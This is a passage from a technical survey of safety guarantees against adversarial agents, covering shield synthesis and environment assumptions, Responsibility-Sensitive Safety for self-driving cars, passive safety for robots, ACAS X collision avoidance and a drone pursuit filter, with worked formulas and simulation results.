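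The agent must also be unable to break the assumed limit itself. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, 2008) requires that the environment can satisfy the assumption whatever the system does. Suppose a designer assumed that the agent will reach its dock within a minute. The agent could then satisfy the conditional specification by never going to the dock, whether or not it stayed safe.

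Restricting the pursuers can never shrink the agent's winning region. Hsain and Almuhammadi prove this by comparing, pass by pass, which states are marked as lost with and without the restriction. Both markings start from the same forbidden states. Suppose that after some number of passes, every state marked in the restricted game is also marked in the unrestricted one. If the next pass marks a pursuer state in the restricted game, some permitted move leads from it to a lost state, and the same move exists in the unrestricted game. If it marks an agent state, all the agent's moves lead to lost states, and the agent has the same moves in both games. In both cases, the state is also marked in the unrestricted game. The proof works only for restrictions on the pursuers, since taking moves away from the agent can enlarge the attractor.

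### Five defensible networks

The network in Hsain and Almuhammadi's study has five machines: a gateway, a web server, a workstation, a database and a backup server. The attacker starts on the gateway. On each turn it can spread to a linked machine or destroy one it has compromised, but it can choose to destroy at most twice. The defender can inspect, disconnect, reconnect or repair a machine. The defender must keep at least three machines running and prevent the database and the backup from both being compromised or destroyed at the same time.

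The game has 150,000 states, of which 100,000 violate the defender's specification from the start. The marking rules out another 26,270, which leaves 23,730 in the winning region. The researchers then changed one feature at a time and let a defender and an attacker learn against each other within the winning region.

| Network | Winning region (states) | Defender's actions the shield permits, on average | Machines kept clean |
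|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23,730 | 71.8% | 53.9% |
| Many more links | 23,310 | 70.7% | 22.7% |
| No limit on destruction | 20,526 | 46.3% | 47.5% |
| Only two machines must keep running | 33,966 | 81.8% | 77.9% |
| One shortcut removed | 23,858 | 73.3% | 80.7% |

All five networks are defensible. The defender did worst in the network with many more links and best in the one without the shortcut, a forgotten remote-access link from the gateway straight to the workstation. The defender's winning regions in these two networks differ by only 548 states. Hsain and Almuhammadi explain that links like the shortcut mainly affect how fast the attacker spreads. Whether a network is defensible depends only on whether the defender has a safe reply, which these links hardly affect.

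The third row shows that safety can be guaranteed with or without the limit on destruction. The defender could therefore use the shield computed for an unlimited attacker, though that shield permits 46.3% of the defender's actions on average, compared with 71.8% when the limit is assumed. A designer considering an assumption should first solve the game without it, since safety may already be guaranteed.

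Training results alone could have given the wrong impression of how much the limit helps the defender. Early in training, the defender did better against the unlimited attacker than against the limited one, because the unlimited attacker used more of its random trial moves on destruction, which never reduces the number of clean machines. This difference disappeared only after 1,769 of the 3,000 training episodes.

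### Finding a missing assumption

When no safe strategy exists, the solved game contains a winning strategy for the adversary, which shows the designer what kind of behaviour to exclude. Alur, Moarref and Topcu, in *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications*, turn this into an automatic search:

1. Compute a winning strategy for the adversary.
2. Find simple statements that hold whenever the adversary follows it, such as "this signal is always on".
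3. Add the opposite of one of these statements as an assumption, so that the adversary can no longer use the strategy.
4. Solve the game again, and repeat if the adversary still wins.

Ruling out one winning strategy is often not enough to restore the guarantee. On the ring, the pursuers can win by both stepping closer on every turn. If a designer assumed that only one of them moves per turn, they would still win by alternating. With the limit of three steps in total, the designer would need no further assumption.

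The search can also produce an assumption that nobody intended. In one example, a system must grant requests, but a "clear" signal from the environment blocks grants. Alur and colleagues list three repairs that make the specification realizable, and two of them imply that the environment never sends the signal. Alur and colleagues therefore let the user choose among the candidates. Any repair the algorithm returns makes the specification realizable, but it may miss some repairs because it searches only to a fixed depth.

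Chatterjee and colleagues work directly on the game graph. They first compute the set of states from which the two sides could keep play safe if they cooperated, then forbid every environment move that leaves this set. They prove that these moves are the unique smallest set that can be forbidden to make safety achievable without excluding any safe play.

In a chase, this method gives a useless answer. Cooperative pursuers could stand still, so the set contains every state in which the agent is free. A pursuer's move leaves the set only if it lands on the agent, so the computed assumption is that no pursuer ever catches the agent. *Computing Adequately Permissive Assumptions for Synthesis* (2023) builds assumptions from three simple templates in polynomial time, but it has the same problem. Its assumptions must allow every play in which both sides cooperate to achieve the goal, so in a chase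 they must allow every play in which the agent survives. A useful limit on pursuers must also exclude some harmless behaviour, and the designer must decide which.

There may be no single weakest assumption that is sufficient. Suppose an agent must commit to a north or south exit, and a pursuer can lock exits. The agent is safe if it can assume that the north exit stays open, or if it can assume that the south exit does. It is not safe if it can assume only that at least one stays open, because the pursuer can wait for the agent to commit and then lock the exit it chose. A single weakest assumption would have to allow everything that either of the first two allows, which would let the pursuer do exactly this. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which a system must hold its output high until one signal arrives or low until another does.

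Counting forbidden moves does not always single out one assumption either, since they also show a game in which forbidding either of two single moves is enough. Cavezza, Alrajeh and György (2019) look for minimal sets of assumptions within the kind of search that Alur and colleagues use. A minimal set contains no superfluous assumptions, but the ones it contains may still be false.

### When no assumption is justified

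A designer who cannot justify any limit on the adversaries may still be able to keep the safety guarantee by giving up a less important one. Humphrey, Könighofer and colleagues did this for a surveillance drone in *Synthesis of Admissible Shields* (2016). A human operator and a planning program send the drone from waypoint to waypoint, and a shield corrects commands that would break safety rules. One rule is that the drone must leave a restricted zone within two steps.

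An earlier type, the *k*-stabilizing shield, is also guaranteed to hand back control within *k* steps of a mistake. No such shield exists for this mission, for any *k*. Suppose the planner orders the drone to stay in the restricted zone and the shield moves it out to a neighbouring waypoint. The planner keeps issuing commands as if the drone had stayed. Its next waypoint may not be directly connected to the drone's real position, so the shield has to deviate again. With an unlucky series of commands, the drone never gets back on the planner's route.

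An admissible shield returns control to the operator within the smallest number of steps it can guarantee. If it cannot guarantee any number, it makes a correction that would let it return control soonest if later commands happen to help. This is reasonable because the operator does not want to work against the shield. Humphrey and colleagues built such shields for maps of 8, 15 and 31 waypoints. With helpful commands, the drone could catch up within three to seven steps. Computing a shield took between half a second and eleven and a half minutes.

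Only the return of control depends on the operator's cooperation. The shield enforces the safety rules whatever the operator does, so it still needs a non-empty winning region and does not help an agent that is already cornered.

A cornered agent can use a best-effort strategy, which Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin define in *Best-Effort Synthesis* as one that no other strategy dominates. One strategy dominates another if it succeeds against every adversary strategy that the other beats, and against at least one more. At least one best-effort strategy always exists, and if the agent can guarantee its goal, every best-effort strategy does so.

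To find one, Aminof and colleagues divide the possible histories of play into three kinds. In a winning history the agent can still guarantee its goal, in a losing one it can no longer achieve it, and in a pending one it can succeed only if the adversary lets it. The agent follows a winning strategy in winning histories and, in pending ones, a strategy that would succeed if the adversary cooperated. For goals written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must always or eventually happen, finding such a strategy is no harder in the worst case than deciding whether a guarantee exists.

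In a chase, however, the best-effort criterion is very weak. If the agent on the ring has a pursuer two cells away on each side, it can stay or step next to one of them. The pursuers might stand still forever after either move, so both moves keep the history pending and are compatible with a best-effort strategy. Yet against pursuers who move at random, stepping nearly triples the risk over the next two steps. The criterion forbids the agent from walking into a pursuer or leaving the winning region, but the designer needs probabilities or a further assumption to choose between other moves.

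The two approaches are related. *Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (Brenguier, 2016) shows that the weakest assumptions under which a controller exists correspond to particular kinds of strategy. The kind depends on which assumptions the designer allows, and undominated strategies are one example.

### Assumptions about other agents' goals

Some assumptions concern what the other agents are trying to do. The most reliable are about teammates, because the designer can build the assumed behaviour into them. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* gives the example of a line of cars, each of which must stay less than 200 metres behind the car in front without hitting it. A car that considers only itself and the car in front cannot guarantee this, because the car behind might hit it and stop it, and the car in front would then drive out of range.

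The solution is to let each car's shield assume that the car behind will not hit it, which holds because the shield of the car behind enforces it. The rearmost car's shield assumes nothing, the next car's shield relies on the rearmost one, and so on up the line. The order matters because if two shields each guaranteed their own car's safety only on condition that the other car stayed safe, both cars could become unsafe without violating either guarantee.

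With this method, computing the shields for a line of three cars took 3 seconds, compared with 78 minutes for one central shield. For ten cars, a single shield computed in 6.5 seconds could be used in every controlled car. The designer still has to work out what behavior each car should guarantee. Every car except the leader must also carry a shield, so the guarantee can fail if a car without one joins the line and runs into the car ahead.

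Opponents do not use the designer's shields, but they may want to protect themselves. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (September 2026), Wu, Yang and colleagues studied two four-legged robots on a small field, each trying to reach the other's end first. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first trained a safety filter for each robot against an opponent that tried to make it fail. They then trained the robots to win with the filters switched on.

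They prove that if the filters are perfect, each robot can learn a strategy that no safe opponent can exploit. A perfect filter blocks every unsafe action and leaves every safe one unchanged, so an opponent can use any safe strategy with its filter on. Training with the filters had reached a point where neither robot could gain by switching strategies, so the opponent cannot do better by switching to another safe one.

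Assuming that the opponent also stays safe makes the robot hard to beat. The robot's own safety does not depend on this assumption, because each filter already allows for the worst the opponent can do. Against a reckless opponent, a robot with a perfect filter might lose the game but would still avoid a safety violation of its own. A designer could go further and remove from the model every move by which the opponent would endanger itself. Since restricting an adversary never shrinks the winning region, this might create a guarantee where none existed, but the guarantee would fail against an opponent willing to damage itself. Wu and colleagues do not take this step.

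Their learned filters also failed sometimes. In simulation, the robot avoided safety violations in 90.0% of games and won 76.5% of them. Against a human opponent, it stayed safe in eight of ten rounds as the attacker and nine of ten as the defender. The experiments show that training with a filter improves play, but they do not demonstrate a hard guarantee.

### When the pursuers break the limit

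A capable adversary that learns of an assumption has a reason to break it, and breaking it can do more harm than removing a safety margin. Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel (2026) point out in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* that a controller may behave arbitrarily once its environment violates an assumption, because its specification doesn't cover that case. On the ring, a shield that relies on the limit of three steps lets the agent walk up to a pursuer that should have no fuel left. If the pursuer has fuel for one more step, it catches the agent at once.

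They also warn that designers may choose an assumption because it makes the problem solvable, whether or not it is true. Automatic searches increase this risk because they look for such assumptions.

A designer can base the guarantee only on limits that the adversary cannot choose to break, such as its top speed, its turning radius or the energy in its battery. In the homicidal chauffeur game, for example, the driver cannot turn more sharply than the car allows. Even then, the designer must know the limits of the most capable pursuer the agent will meet, and somebody may build a faster one. Limits set by convention, such as traffic rules, are weaker because an adversary can break them. Hsain and Almuhammadi mention the rule that power grid engineers plan for up to *k* simultaneous failures, but an attacker may be able to cause more.

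Another response is to monitor the assumption while the agent operates. *INPROVF* (2025), a method that uses language models to help repair robot controllers, defines a violation as an observed change in the environment that the assumptions rule out. This is easy to check, but the monitor detects a violation only after it has happened, which is too late if the forbidden move was the one that caught the agent.

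Monitoring therefore has to come with a response. *Automated Robot Recovery from Assumption Violations of High-Level Specifications* (2024) separates hard assumptions, which a repair may not change, from those it may revise. Georgescu and colleagues adapt the specification to what the monitor has detected and try to give up as little of it as possible.

Georgescu and colleagues' main example is a controller that lets two devices take turns using a shared connection. The original design assumes that the connection is never locked, but in the example somebody locks it. An earlier repair method dropped this assumption, along with the rule against granting access while the connection is locked. If the design instead assumes that the connection always becomes available again eventually, the controller can keep all of its original guarantees. In their case studies, the researchers found repairs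 that preserved every guarantee.

In a chase, a repair restores the guarantee only if the agent's current state lies in the winning region of the new game, and by the time the pursuers break the limit the agent may already be cornered. The designer can prepare by assuming a looser limit than the one expected. If the pursuers on the ring probably have fuel for two steps, a shield designed for three will still work if they have fuel for one more. Since a looser limit can only shrink the winning region, the designer can solve the game for several limits in advance and have the shield use the loosest one under which it can still keep the agent safe. If the pursuers exceed even that limit, control passes to a fallback chosen beforehand, such as landing or taking the action with the lowest estimated risk.

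## What can cars, robots and aircraft guarantee among other vehicles?

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) argue that no car can be guaranteed to avoid every crash, because other drivers could choose to hit it. The three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. Their example is a car in a middle lane of a highway, with other cars in front, behind and on both sides. Whatever it does, one of them could still crash into it.

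### The surrounded car

In a safety game, the central car is the agent and its neighbours are the pursuers. The neighbours may do anything their engines, brakes and steering allow, and the central car must avoid every collision. In these terms, the claim is that the central car is cornered.

The claim depends more on letting the neighbours do anything than on how many there are. Suppose there is only one neighbour, driving alongside, and cars can move sideways independently of their forward speed. If the neighbour has the same limits as the central car and immediately matches every change in its forward speed, it stays level while it closes in. The central car eventually runs out of road, so it cannot guarantee its safety against even one such neighbour.

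The other cars matter more when the neighbour is merely careless. If a neighbour 1.5 metres away swerves in with a sideways acceleration of 2 m/s², without changing its forward speed, it makes contact after 1.2 seconds. If the central car brakes at 8 m/s² from the start of the swerve, it drops back 6 metres by then, which is more than the length of most cars. The central car escapes if there is room behind, but not if another car is following 3 metres behind and fails to brake.

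Shalev-Shwartz and coauthors argue that a car cannot simply stay out of such positions, because every highway with more than two lanes leads to them. A car that had to avoid them could never leave the parking lot, and even a parked car has no guarantee of safety, since somebody can drive into it. Naumann, Lauer and Stiller (2018), in *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic*, agree that avoiding every situation in which others could cause a collision is neither meaningful nor possible. Keeping a space open on one side is still sensible because a crash then usually takes two mistakes by other drivers instead of one, but this lowers the risk without guaranteeing safety.

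Designers could also rely on test mileage instead of guarantees. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues put the rate of fatal accidents at one per million hours of human driving and suggest that the public will want machines to be a thousand times safer. Demonstrating a rate of one per billion hours takes at least a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. Even then, a car that exactly met this rate would have a 37% chance of finishing the test without a fatal accident, just as a perfect car would. Designers would also have to repeat the test after any change to the planning software.

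### Promising not to cause a crash

Shalev-Shwartz and coauthors propose a narrower guarantee, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), under which the car will not cause a crash, though it may be involved in one. RSS turns the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematical rules, starting from five principles. The car should not hit the car in front, cut in recklessly, or insist on right of way. It should also be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another.

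For the first principle, the rear car has to keep a safe distance. The worst case is that the front car brakes as hard as it is assumed to be able to, while the rear car accelerates throughout its response time and then brakes only gently. Let *v*ᵣ and *v*_f be the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ the response time, *a* the rear car's greatest acceleration during that time, *b* the least braking it promises afterwards, and *B* the hardest braking it expects from the front car. The safe distance is

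*d* = *v*ᵣρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*ᵣ + *a*ρ)² / (2*b*) − *v*_f² / (2*B*),

or zero if this is negative. The first three terms are the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the distance the front car covers before it stops.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 kilometres per hour), with ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 2, *b* = 4 and *B* = 8 m/s². During its response time the rear car travels 15.25 metres and speeds up to 31 m/s. It then needs another 120.1 metres to stop. The front car stops in 56.25 metres, so the safe distance is about 79 metres.

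At this distance or more, the rear car may drive in any way. If the gap falls below this distance, the car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. The formula ensures that it does not hit the front car in the meantime. The same argument applies each time the gap becomes too small, so the rear car never hits the front car as long as the assumptions hold.

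The rear car cannot inspect the front car's brakes, so it is hard to choose what to assume about them. The table shows the downside of a more cautious assumption on a road where every car is 5 metres long and keeps exactly the safe distance.

| Hardest braking expected from the front car | Safe distance at 30 m/s | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 79 m | 1,280 |
| 10 m/s² | 90 m | 1,130 |
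| no limit | 135 m | 770 |

If the safe distance is calculated for a front car that brakes at no more than 8 m/s², but that car brakes at 9, the proof no longer applies. In the worst case, a rear car that brakes at only 4 m/s² hits the front car at about 7 m/s. But if the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² after its response time, it stops within 76 metres and avoids a collision even if the front car stops instantly. Much of the real margin therefore comes from calculating the distance for gentle braking when the rear car can brake harder. A designer who counted on the full 8 m/s² could reduce the safe distance to 19 metres, but would lose this reserve. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because the values determine what drivers may assume about one another.

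### Why the rules for each pair can be combined

A car has to follow these rules with respect to every other car at once. On a straight road the rules do not conflict, although pairwise guarantees often do. Each car ahead puts an upper limit on the following car's acceleration, and the following car can satisfy all the limits by obeying the lowest. Two cars side by side must both stop moving towards each other, and a car with a neighbour on each side can do this by holding its position in the lane.

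The rules are compatible because only the rear car has to keep a safe distance. Shalev-Shwartz and coauthors point out that a small change would make them incompatible. If the front car also had to speed up when somebody approached fast from behind, it could be required to accelerate for the car behind and brake for the car ahead, like the agent caught between two pursuers in a corridor. RSS avoids this conflict by not requiring the front car to protect itself from the car behind.

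Conflicts return where roads merge or cross, because a car might have to keep straight on with respect to one route and follow the curve of another. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore use different definitions there, including priority rules. They also require a car to take evasive action when somebody else breaks the rules, if it can do so without breaking them with respect to anyone else. The car plans this manoeuvre assuming that the offender will carry on as before, so an offender who keeps changing course may still hit it.

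On a road where all lanes run in the same or directly opposite directions, cars provably never collide if they all follow the rules. If only the agent follows them, other cars can still crash into it.

### Proofs and objections

*Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) sets out the proof for one car following another. It shows that the gap is smallest either at the start or when the rear car has stopped, so checking those two moments is enough. This depends on the rear car's braking rate, *b*, being smaller than the front car's maximum braking rate, *B*. Suppose a car travelling at 30 m/s can brake at 8 m/s² and responds instantly, while the lorry ahead travels at 20 m/s and can brake at no more than 4 m/s². The formula gives a safe distance of 6.25 metres. But if both brake at their limits, the gap must shrink by 12.5 metres before their speeds match, so the car hits the lorry while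 both are still moving. A designer who uses the real braking limits of a sports car and a lorry could therefore get an unsafe distance from the formula.

Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, checked the longitudinal rules with KeYmaera X, a program that verifies proofs about systems combining computer decisions with continuous motion. Their proof for cars travelling in the same direction follows one inequality through the whole drive:

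*x*ᵣ + *v*ᵣ² / (2*b*) ≤ *x*_f + *v*_f² / (2*B*),

where *x*ᵣ and *x*_f are the cars' positions. It means that the rear car, braking gently, would stop no further along the road than the front car would if it braked as hard as assumed. They also proved that the safe distance cannot be any shorter. If the initial gap is smaller by any amount, however tiny, some permitted behaviour leads to a crash.

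These proofs cover two cars in one lane, travelling in the same direction or towards each other. Strauss and Mitsch leave sideways movement to future work, because a car can change its sideways direction without first stopping. They also derive monitors that check whether a running controller follows the verified model. In one test, a faulty controller accelerated for one step too long, and the monitor raised an alarm while there was still time to avoid the crash.

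Critics have accepted the basic idea but found gaps in it. Hasuo considers zero accidents unrealistic because human drivers will not always follow the rules. He also notes that the five principles are informal, so whether a particular response satisfies them is partly open to argument. Naumann and colleagues object that the planning method accompanying RSS corrects small errors in predicting other cars by replanning often, but does not address who goes first when two paths cross. Their own planner expects others to cooperate and runs a separate safety planner in case they do not.

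If the car behind fails to brake, RSS can establish that its driver was at fault, but the passengers in front may still be injured. Hasuo regards this clear division of responsibility as a major benefit, because uncertainty about liability discourages manufacturers from deploying self-driving cars.

### What standards and regulators ask for

Regulators do not demand absolute safety either. IEEE 2846, an engineering standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of behaviour designers must make assumptions about, such as how hard the car ahead may brake, but does not prescribe what values to assume. Hasuo singles it out among the efforts to bring RSS into standards.

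UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping forbids the system from causing collisions that are "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", according to the text in the legal database Lexploria. Its next sentence deals with collisions that the system can safely avoid without causing another, much like the fifth principle of RSS.

In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. The January draft, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) summarises, says that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision". It also requires the system to try to reduce the severity of a collision it cannot avoid, which covers a car that is already cornered. The manufacturer has to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable, but the draft sets no numerical performance requirements.

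The adopted rules also require the system to drive at least as well as a competent human, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The practical meaning of this standard is still under discussion. In May 2026 the United Kingdom proposed that manufacturers explain how they apply it, and GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026) records that they could do so by comparing the system with a model driver or by judging its behaviour directly. A manufacturer could presumably use RSS in such an argument, but these requirements do not oblige it to.

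The rules exist in two versions, one for each of two international agreements. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* quotes a UN official who expects them to enter into force in January 2027. Sidley explains that they do not automatically become law in the United States, because countries that have joined only the 1998 agreement decide for themselves whether to adopt them.

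None of this protects a car from drivers who set out to trap it. A manufacturer could reasonably argue that such a trap was neither foreseeable nor preventable.

### Robots that stop before they are hit

Roboticists call a cornered position an inevitable collision state, a term that Thierry Fraichard and Hajime Asama define in *Inevitable collision states* (2004). Their definition captures the failure of pairwise guarantees in a single formula. Let *C*ᵢ(φ) be the set of states from which manoeuvre φ leads to a collision with obstacle *i*. Manoeuvre φ fails if it hits any of the obstacles, and a state is an inevitable collision state if every manoeuvre fails. The full set is therefore

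⋂ over φ of ( ⋃ over *i* of *C*ᵢ(φ) ).

Suppose a robot approaches a T-junction too fast to stop, and one van is about to block the left arm while another blocks the right. The robot could avoid either van alone, but not both. A designer who worked out the inevitable collision states for each van separately and then combined them would miss this state, because the vans have to be combined before checking whether every possible manoeuvre leads to a collision.

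Computing the set of inevitable collision states over all manoeuvres is usually too slow, so Fraichard and Asama suggest using only a few. This errs on the safe side, because it makes some escapable states look inevitable. Leaving out obstacles is unsafe, because some states where a collision is inevitable then look escapable.

The calculation also depends on where the obstacles will go. If they follow known paths, they are pursuers with no choices. If they may go anywhere at up to some top speed, the designer has to treat every place they could reach as occupied, and this region grows over time. Unless the robot can outrun them, it eventually has nowhere left to go, so almost every state is an inevitable collision state.

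Sara Bouraine, Fraichard and Hassen Salhi (2012), in *Provably safe navigation for mobile robots with limited field-of-views in dynamic environments*, therefore settle for passive safety, which means that the robot may still be hit, but only when it is at rest. The robot only has to be able to stop in time, so the designer needs to predict the obstacles' movements only until it has stopped.

Stefan Mitsch, Khalil Ghorbal, David Vogelbacher and André Platzer (2017) proved this property with KeYmaera X in *Formal verification of obstacle avoidance and navigation of ground robots*. Their obstacles may move in any direction at up to a speed *V*. The robot checks its surroundings at least every ε seconds, can accelerate at up to *A* and brake at *b*, and is moving at speed *s*. It may keep driving freely until the next check only if its distance from the obstacle is greater than

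*s*² / (2*b*) + *Vs* / *b* + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*A*ε²/2 + ε(*s* + *V*)).

The first two terms are the distances the robot and the obstacle could cover while the robot brakes from its current speed. The third accounts for the robot accelerating until its next check. For a robot moving at 1 m/s, with *A* = 1 m/s², *b* = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, and a person walking at up to 1.5 m/s, the distance is 1.38 metres. If the person is closer than that, the robot has to brake.

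The condition works equally well with many obstacles. Braking is the right response to every obstacle, so two of them can never require conflicting actions, and the robot can check each one separately. Passive safety therefore avoids the main weakness of pairwise guarantees, but only because it does not require the robot to avoid being caught. On the ring of six cells, two pursuers would reach a robot that had stopped.

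A stationary robot can still be a hazard if it stops right in front of someone. Mitsch and colleagues also proved a stronger property, passive friendly safety, under which the robot leaves the other party enough room to stop. If the person in the example needs half a second to react and then slows down at 1.5 m/s², the robot must leave another 1.5 metres, or 2.88 metres in total. This protects people who are paying attention and want to avoid a collision, but not those who keep walking.

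The proofs also extend to robots whose sensors and motors are inaccurate within known limits, but they still require a correct upper limit on the obstacle's speed. If that limit is set for pedestrians, a cyclist at 5 m/s could reach the robot before it stops.

### Aircraft that cannot stop

Airliners have no equivalent of passive safety because they have to keep moving. Their last protection against a mid-air collision is a computer that tells the pilots to climb, descend or level off. ACAS X, a family of such systems designed to replace the older TCAS, has versions for airliners and drones.

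Its designers modelled an encounter with one other aircraft, the intruder, as a Markov decision process and computed in advance the expected penalty for each instruction in each situation. With several intruders, the system looks up the penalties for each one separately and combines them to choose a single instruction. James Chryssanthacopoulos and Mykel Kochenderfer (2012) compared ways of combining them in *Decomposition Methods for Optimized Collision Avoidance with Multiple Threats*. They describe encounters with several intruders as rare but difficult.

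For example, suppose one intruder is descending from above and another is climbing from below. The costs for the upper intruder favour a descent, and those for the lower one favour a climb. Levelling off may look acceptable against each intruder separately, because the aircraft could later descend away from the first or climb away from the second, but it cannot do both. The combined cost can therefore understate the danger, for the same reason that the Pac-Man shield could miss an encirclement when it computed the risk from each ghost separately.

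The formal proofs for ACAS X avoid this problem by considering only one intruder. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues worked out the positions from which an instruction is safe if the pilots follow it and the intruder does not manoeuvre. They compared these positions with a development version of ACAS X and found cases where its instructions did not meet the conditions of their theorem.

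Rachel Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2022) dropped the assumption about the intruder's course in *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*. They treated the encounter as a game in which both aircraft make their own decisions, and proved conditions under which the agent always has a manoeuvre that prevents a collision. Within the limits of the model, this guarantee holds even against a hostile intruder, but it covers only one intruder at a time.

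### Drones that allow for pursuit

In August 2026, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested a filter for drones that may be chased. *A Temporal Barrier Framework for Collision Avoidance in Multi-Agent Autonomous Aerial Vehicles* measures danger by the adversarial time-to-collision. This is the shortest time in which another aircraft, pursuing as hard as its speed and acceleration allow, could reach a drone that keeps its present course and speed. The filter is a control barrier function that tries to keep this time above a threshold.

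Distance alone can't distinguish two drones flying apart from two flying towards each other. The usual time-to-collision, which assumes that both drones hold their course, is almost always infinite in three dimensions because two straight paths seldom meet. The adversarial time-to-collision is always finite if the pursuer's top speed exceeds the agent's current speed and the pursuer can accelerate in every direction.

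The measure deliberately assumes that the pursuer chooses the best chase and the agent does not react. The researchers can therefore compute it for one pair of drones at a time and add one constraint per pair to the filter, without solving a game. But the measure does not determine who would win the encounter, and the constraints for several pursuers may be impossible to satisfy together.

The tested version of the filter also assumes that the pursuer follows a particular steering rule, because computing the best possible chase takes too long in flight. A neural network trained on ten million examples then estimates how long this pursuer would need. The network can overestimate or underestimate that time, so the tested filter has no formal guarantee, even against a single pursuer that follows the assumed rule.

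In the main simulation, eight drones flew between randomly placed waypoints while three pursuers each chased the nearest drone. The drones cruised at 250 metres per second and could accelerate to 500. The pursuers' top speed was either 10% lower or 50% higher than the drones' top speed. The table compares the new filter with an ordinary distance-based barrier.

| Pursuers | Collisions per 100 s: no filter | Distance | Time | Waypoints per drone per 100 s: no filter | Distance | Time |
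|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.170 | 0.034 | 0.012 | 2.19 | 0.68 | 1.99 |
| slower | 5.10 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 2.19 | 1.31 | 2.41 |
| faster | 6.69 | 5.08 | 2.54 | 2.19 | 0.66 | 1.27 |

Against faster pursuers, the new filter allowed almost twice as much progress at half the collision rate. Once a pursuer had come within twice the collision distance, drones with the new filter escaped nearly half the time, compared with about 5% of the time with the distance barrier. In these encounters, drones with the new filter turned harder and used more of their capabilities.

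The new filter still had collisions in every setting. Each simulation lasted 50,000 seconds, so the rate of 2.54 per 100 seconds against faster pursuers amounts to about 1,270 collisions. The filter's advantage was much smaller when the drones flew in formation. Against faster pursuers, the new filter then had 4.67 collisions per 100 seconds and the distance barrier had 5.14. Against slower pursuers, the distance barrier had no collisions, while the new filter had 0.028 per 100 seconds, or about 14 in the whole simulation.

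The simulations do not show how many of these collisions a perfect filter could have prevented. Some of the drones may have been cornered, since a pursuer with a large speed advantage can often force a collision. The simulations also did not include a coordinated trap. Several pursuers might chase the same drone, but only because it was the nearest to each of them.

### The promises compared

The table compares these guarantees. Its last column shows who may be harmed or held responsible in events the guarantee does not cover.

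| Approach | What it guarantees | Against whom | Who bears the remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute safety | no collision, whoever causes it | every driver, whatever they do | nobody, but no car in traffic can achieve it |
| Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | the car does not cause a crash | any number of road users who stay within the assumed limits | everyone involved in the crash, with liability falling on whoever broke the rules |
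| UN rules of 2026 | no numerical guarantee; the manufacturer must argue that the risk is not unreasonable | road users whom a competent, careful driver could handle | passengers and other road users |
| Passive safety | the robot is at rest if a collision happens | any number of obstacles below a known top speed | the robot and whoever runs into it |
| Passive friendly safety | the robot also leaves others room to stop | obstacles that react and brake as assumed | people who do not react, and the robot |
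| ACAS X, as proved | no mid-air collision from the verified positions | one intruder | everyone on board, especially when there are several intruders |
| Adversarial time-to-collision, as tested | nothing formally; fewer collisions in most simulations | up to three uncoordinated pursuers | the drones and their operators |
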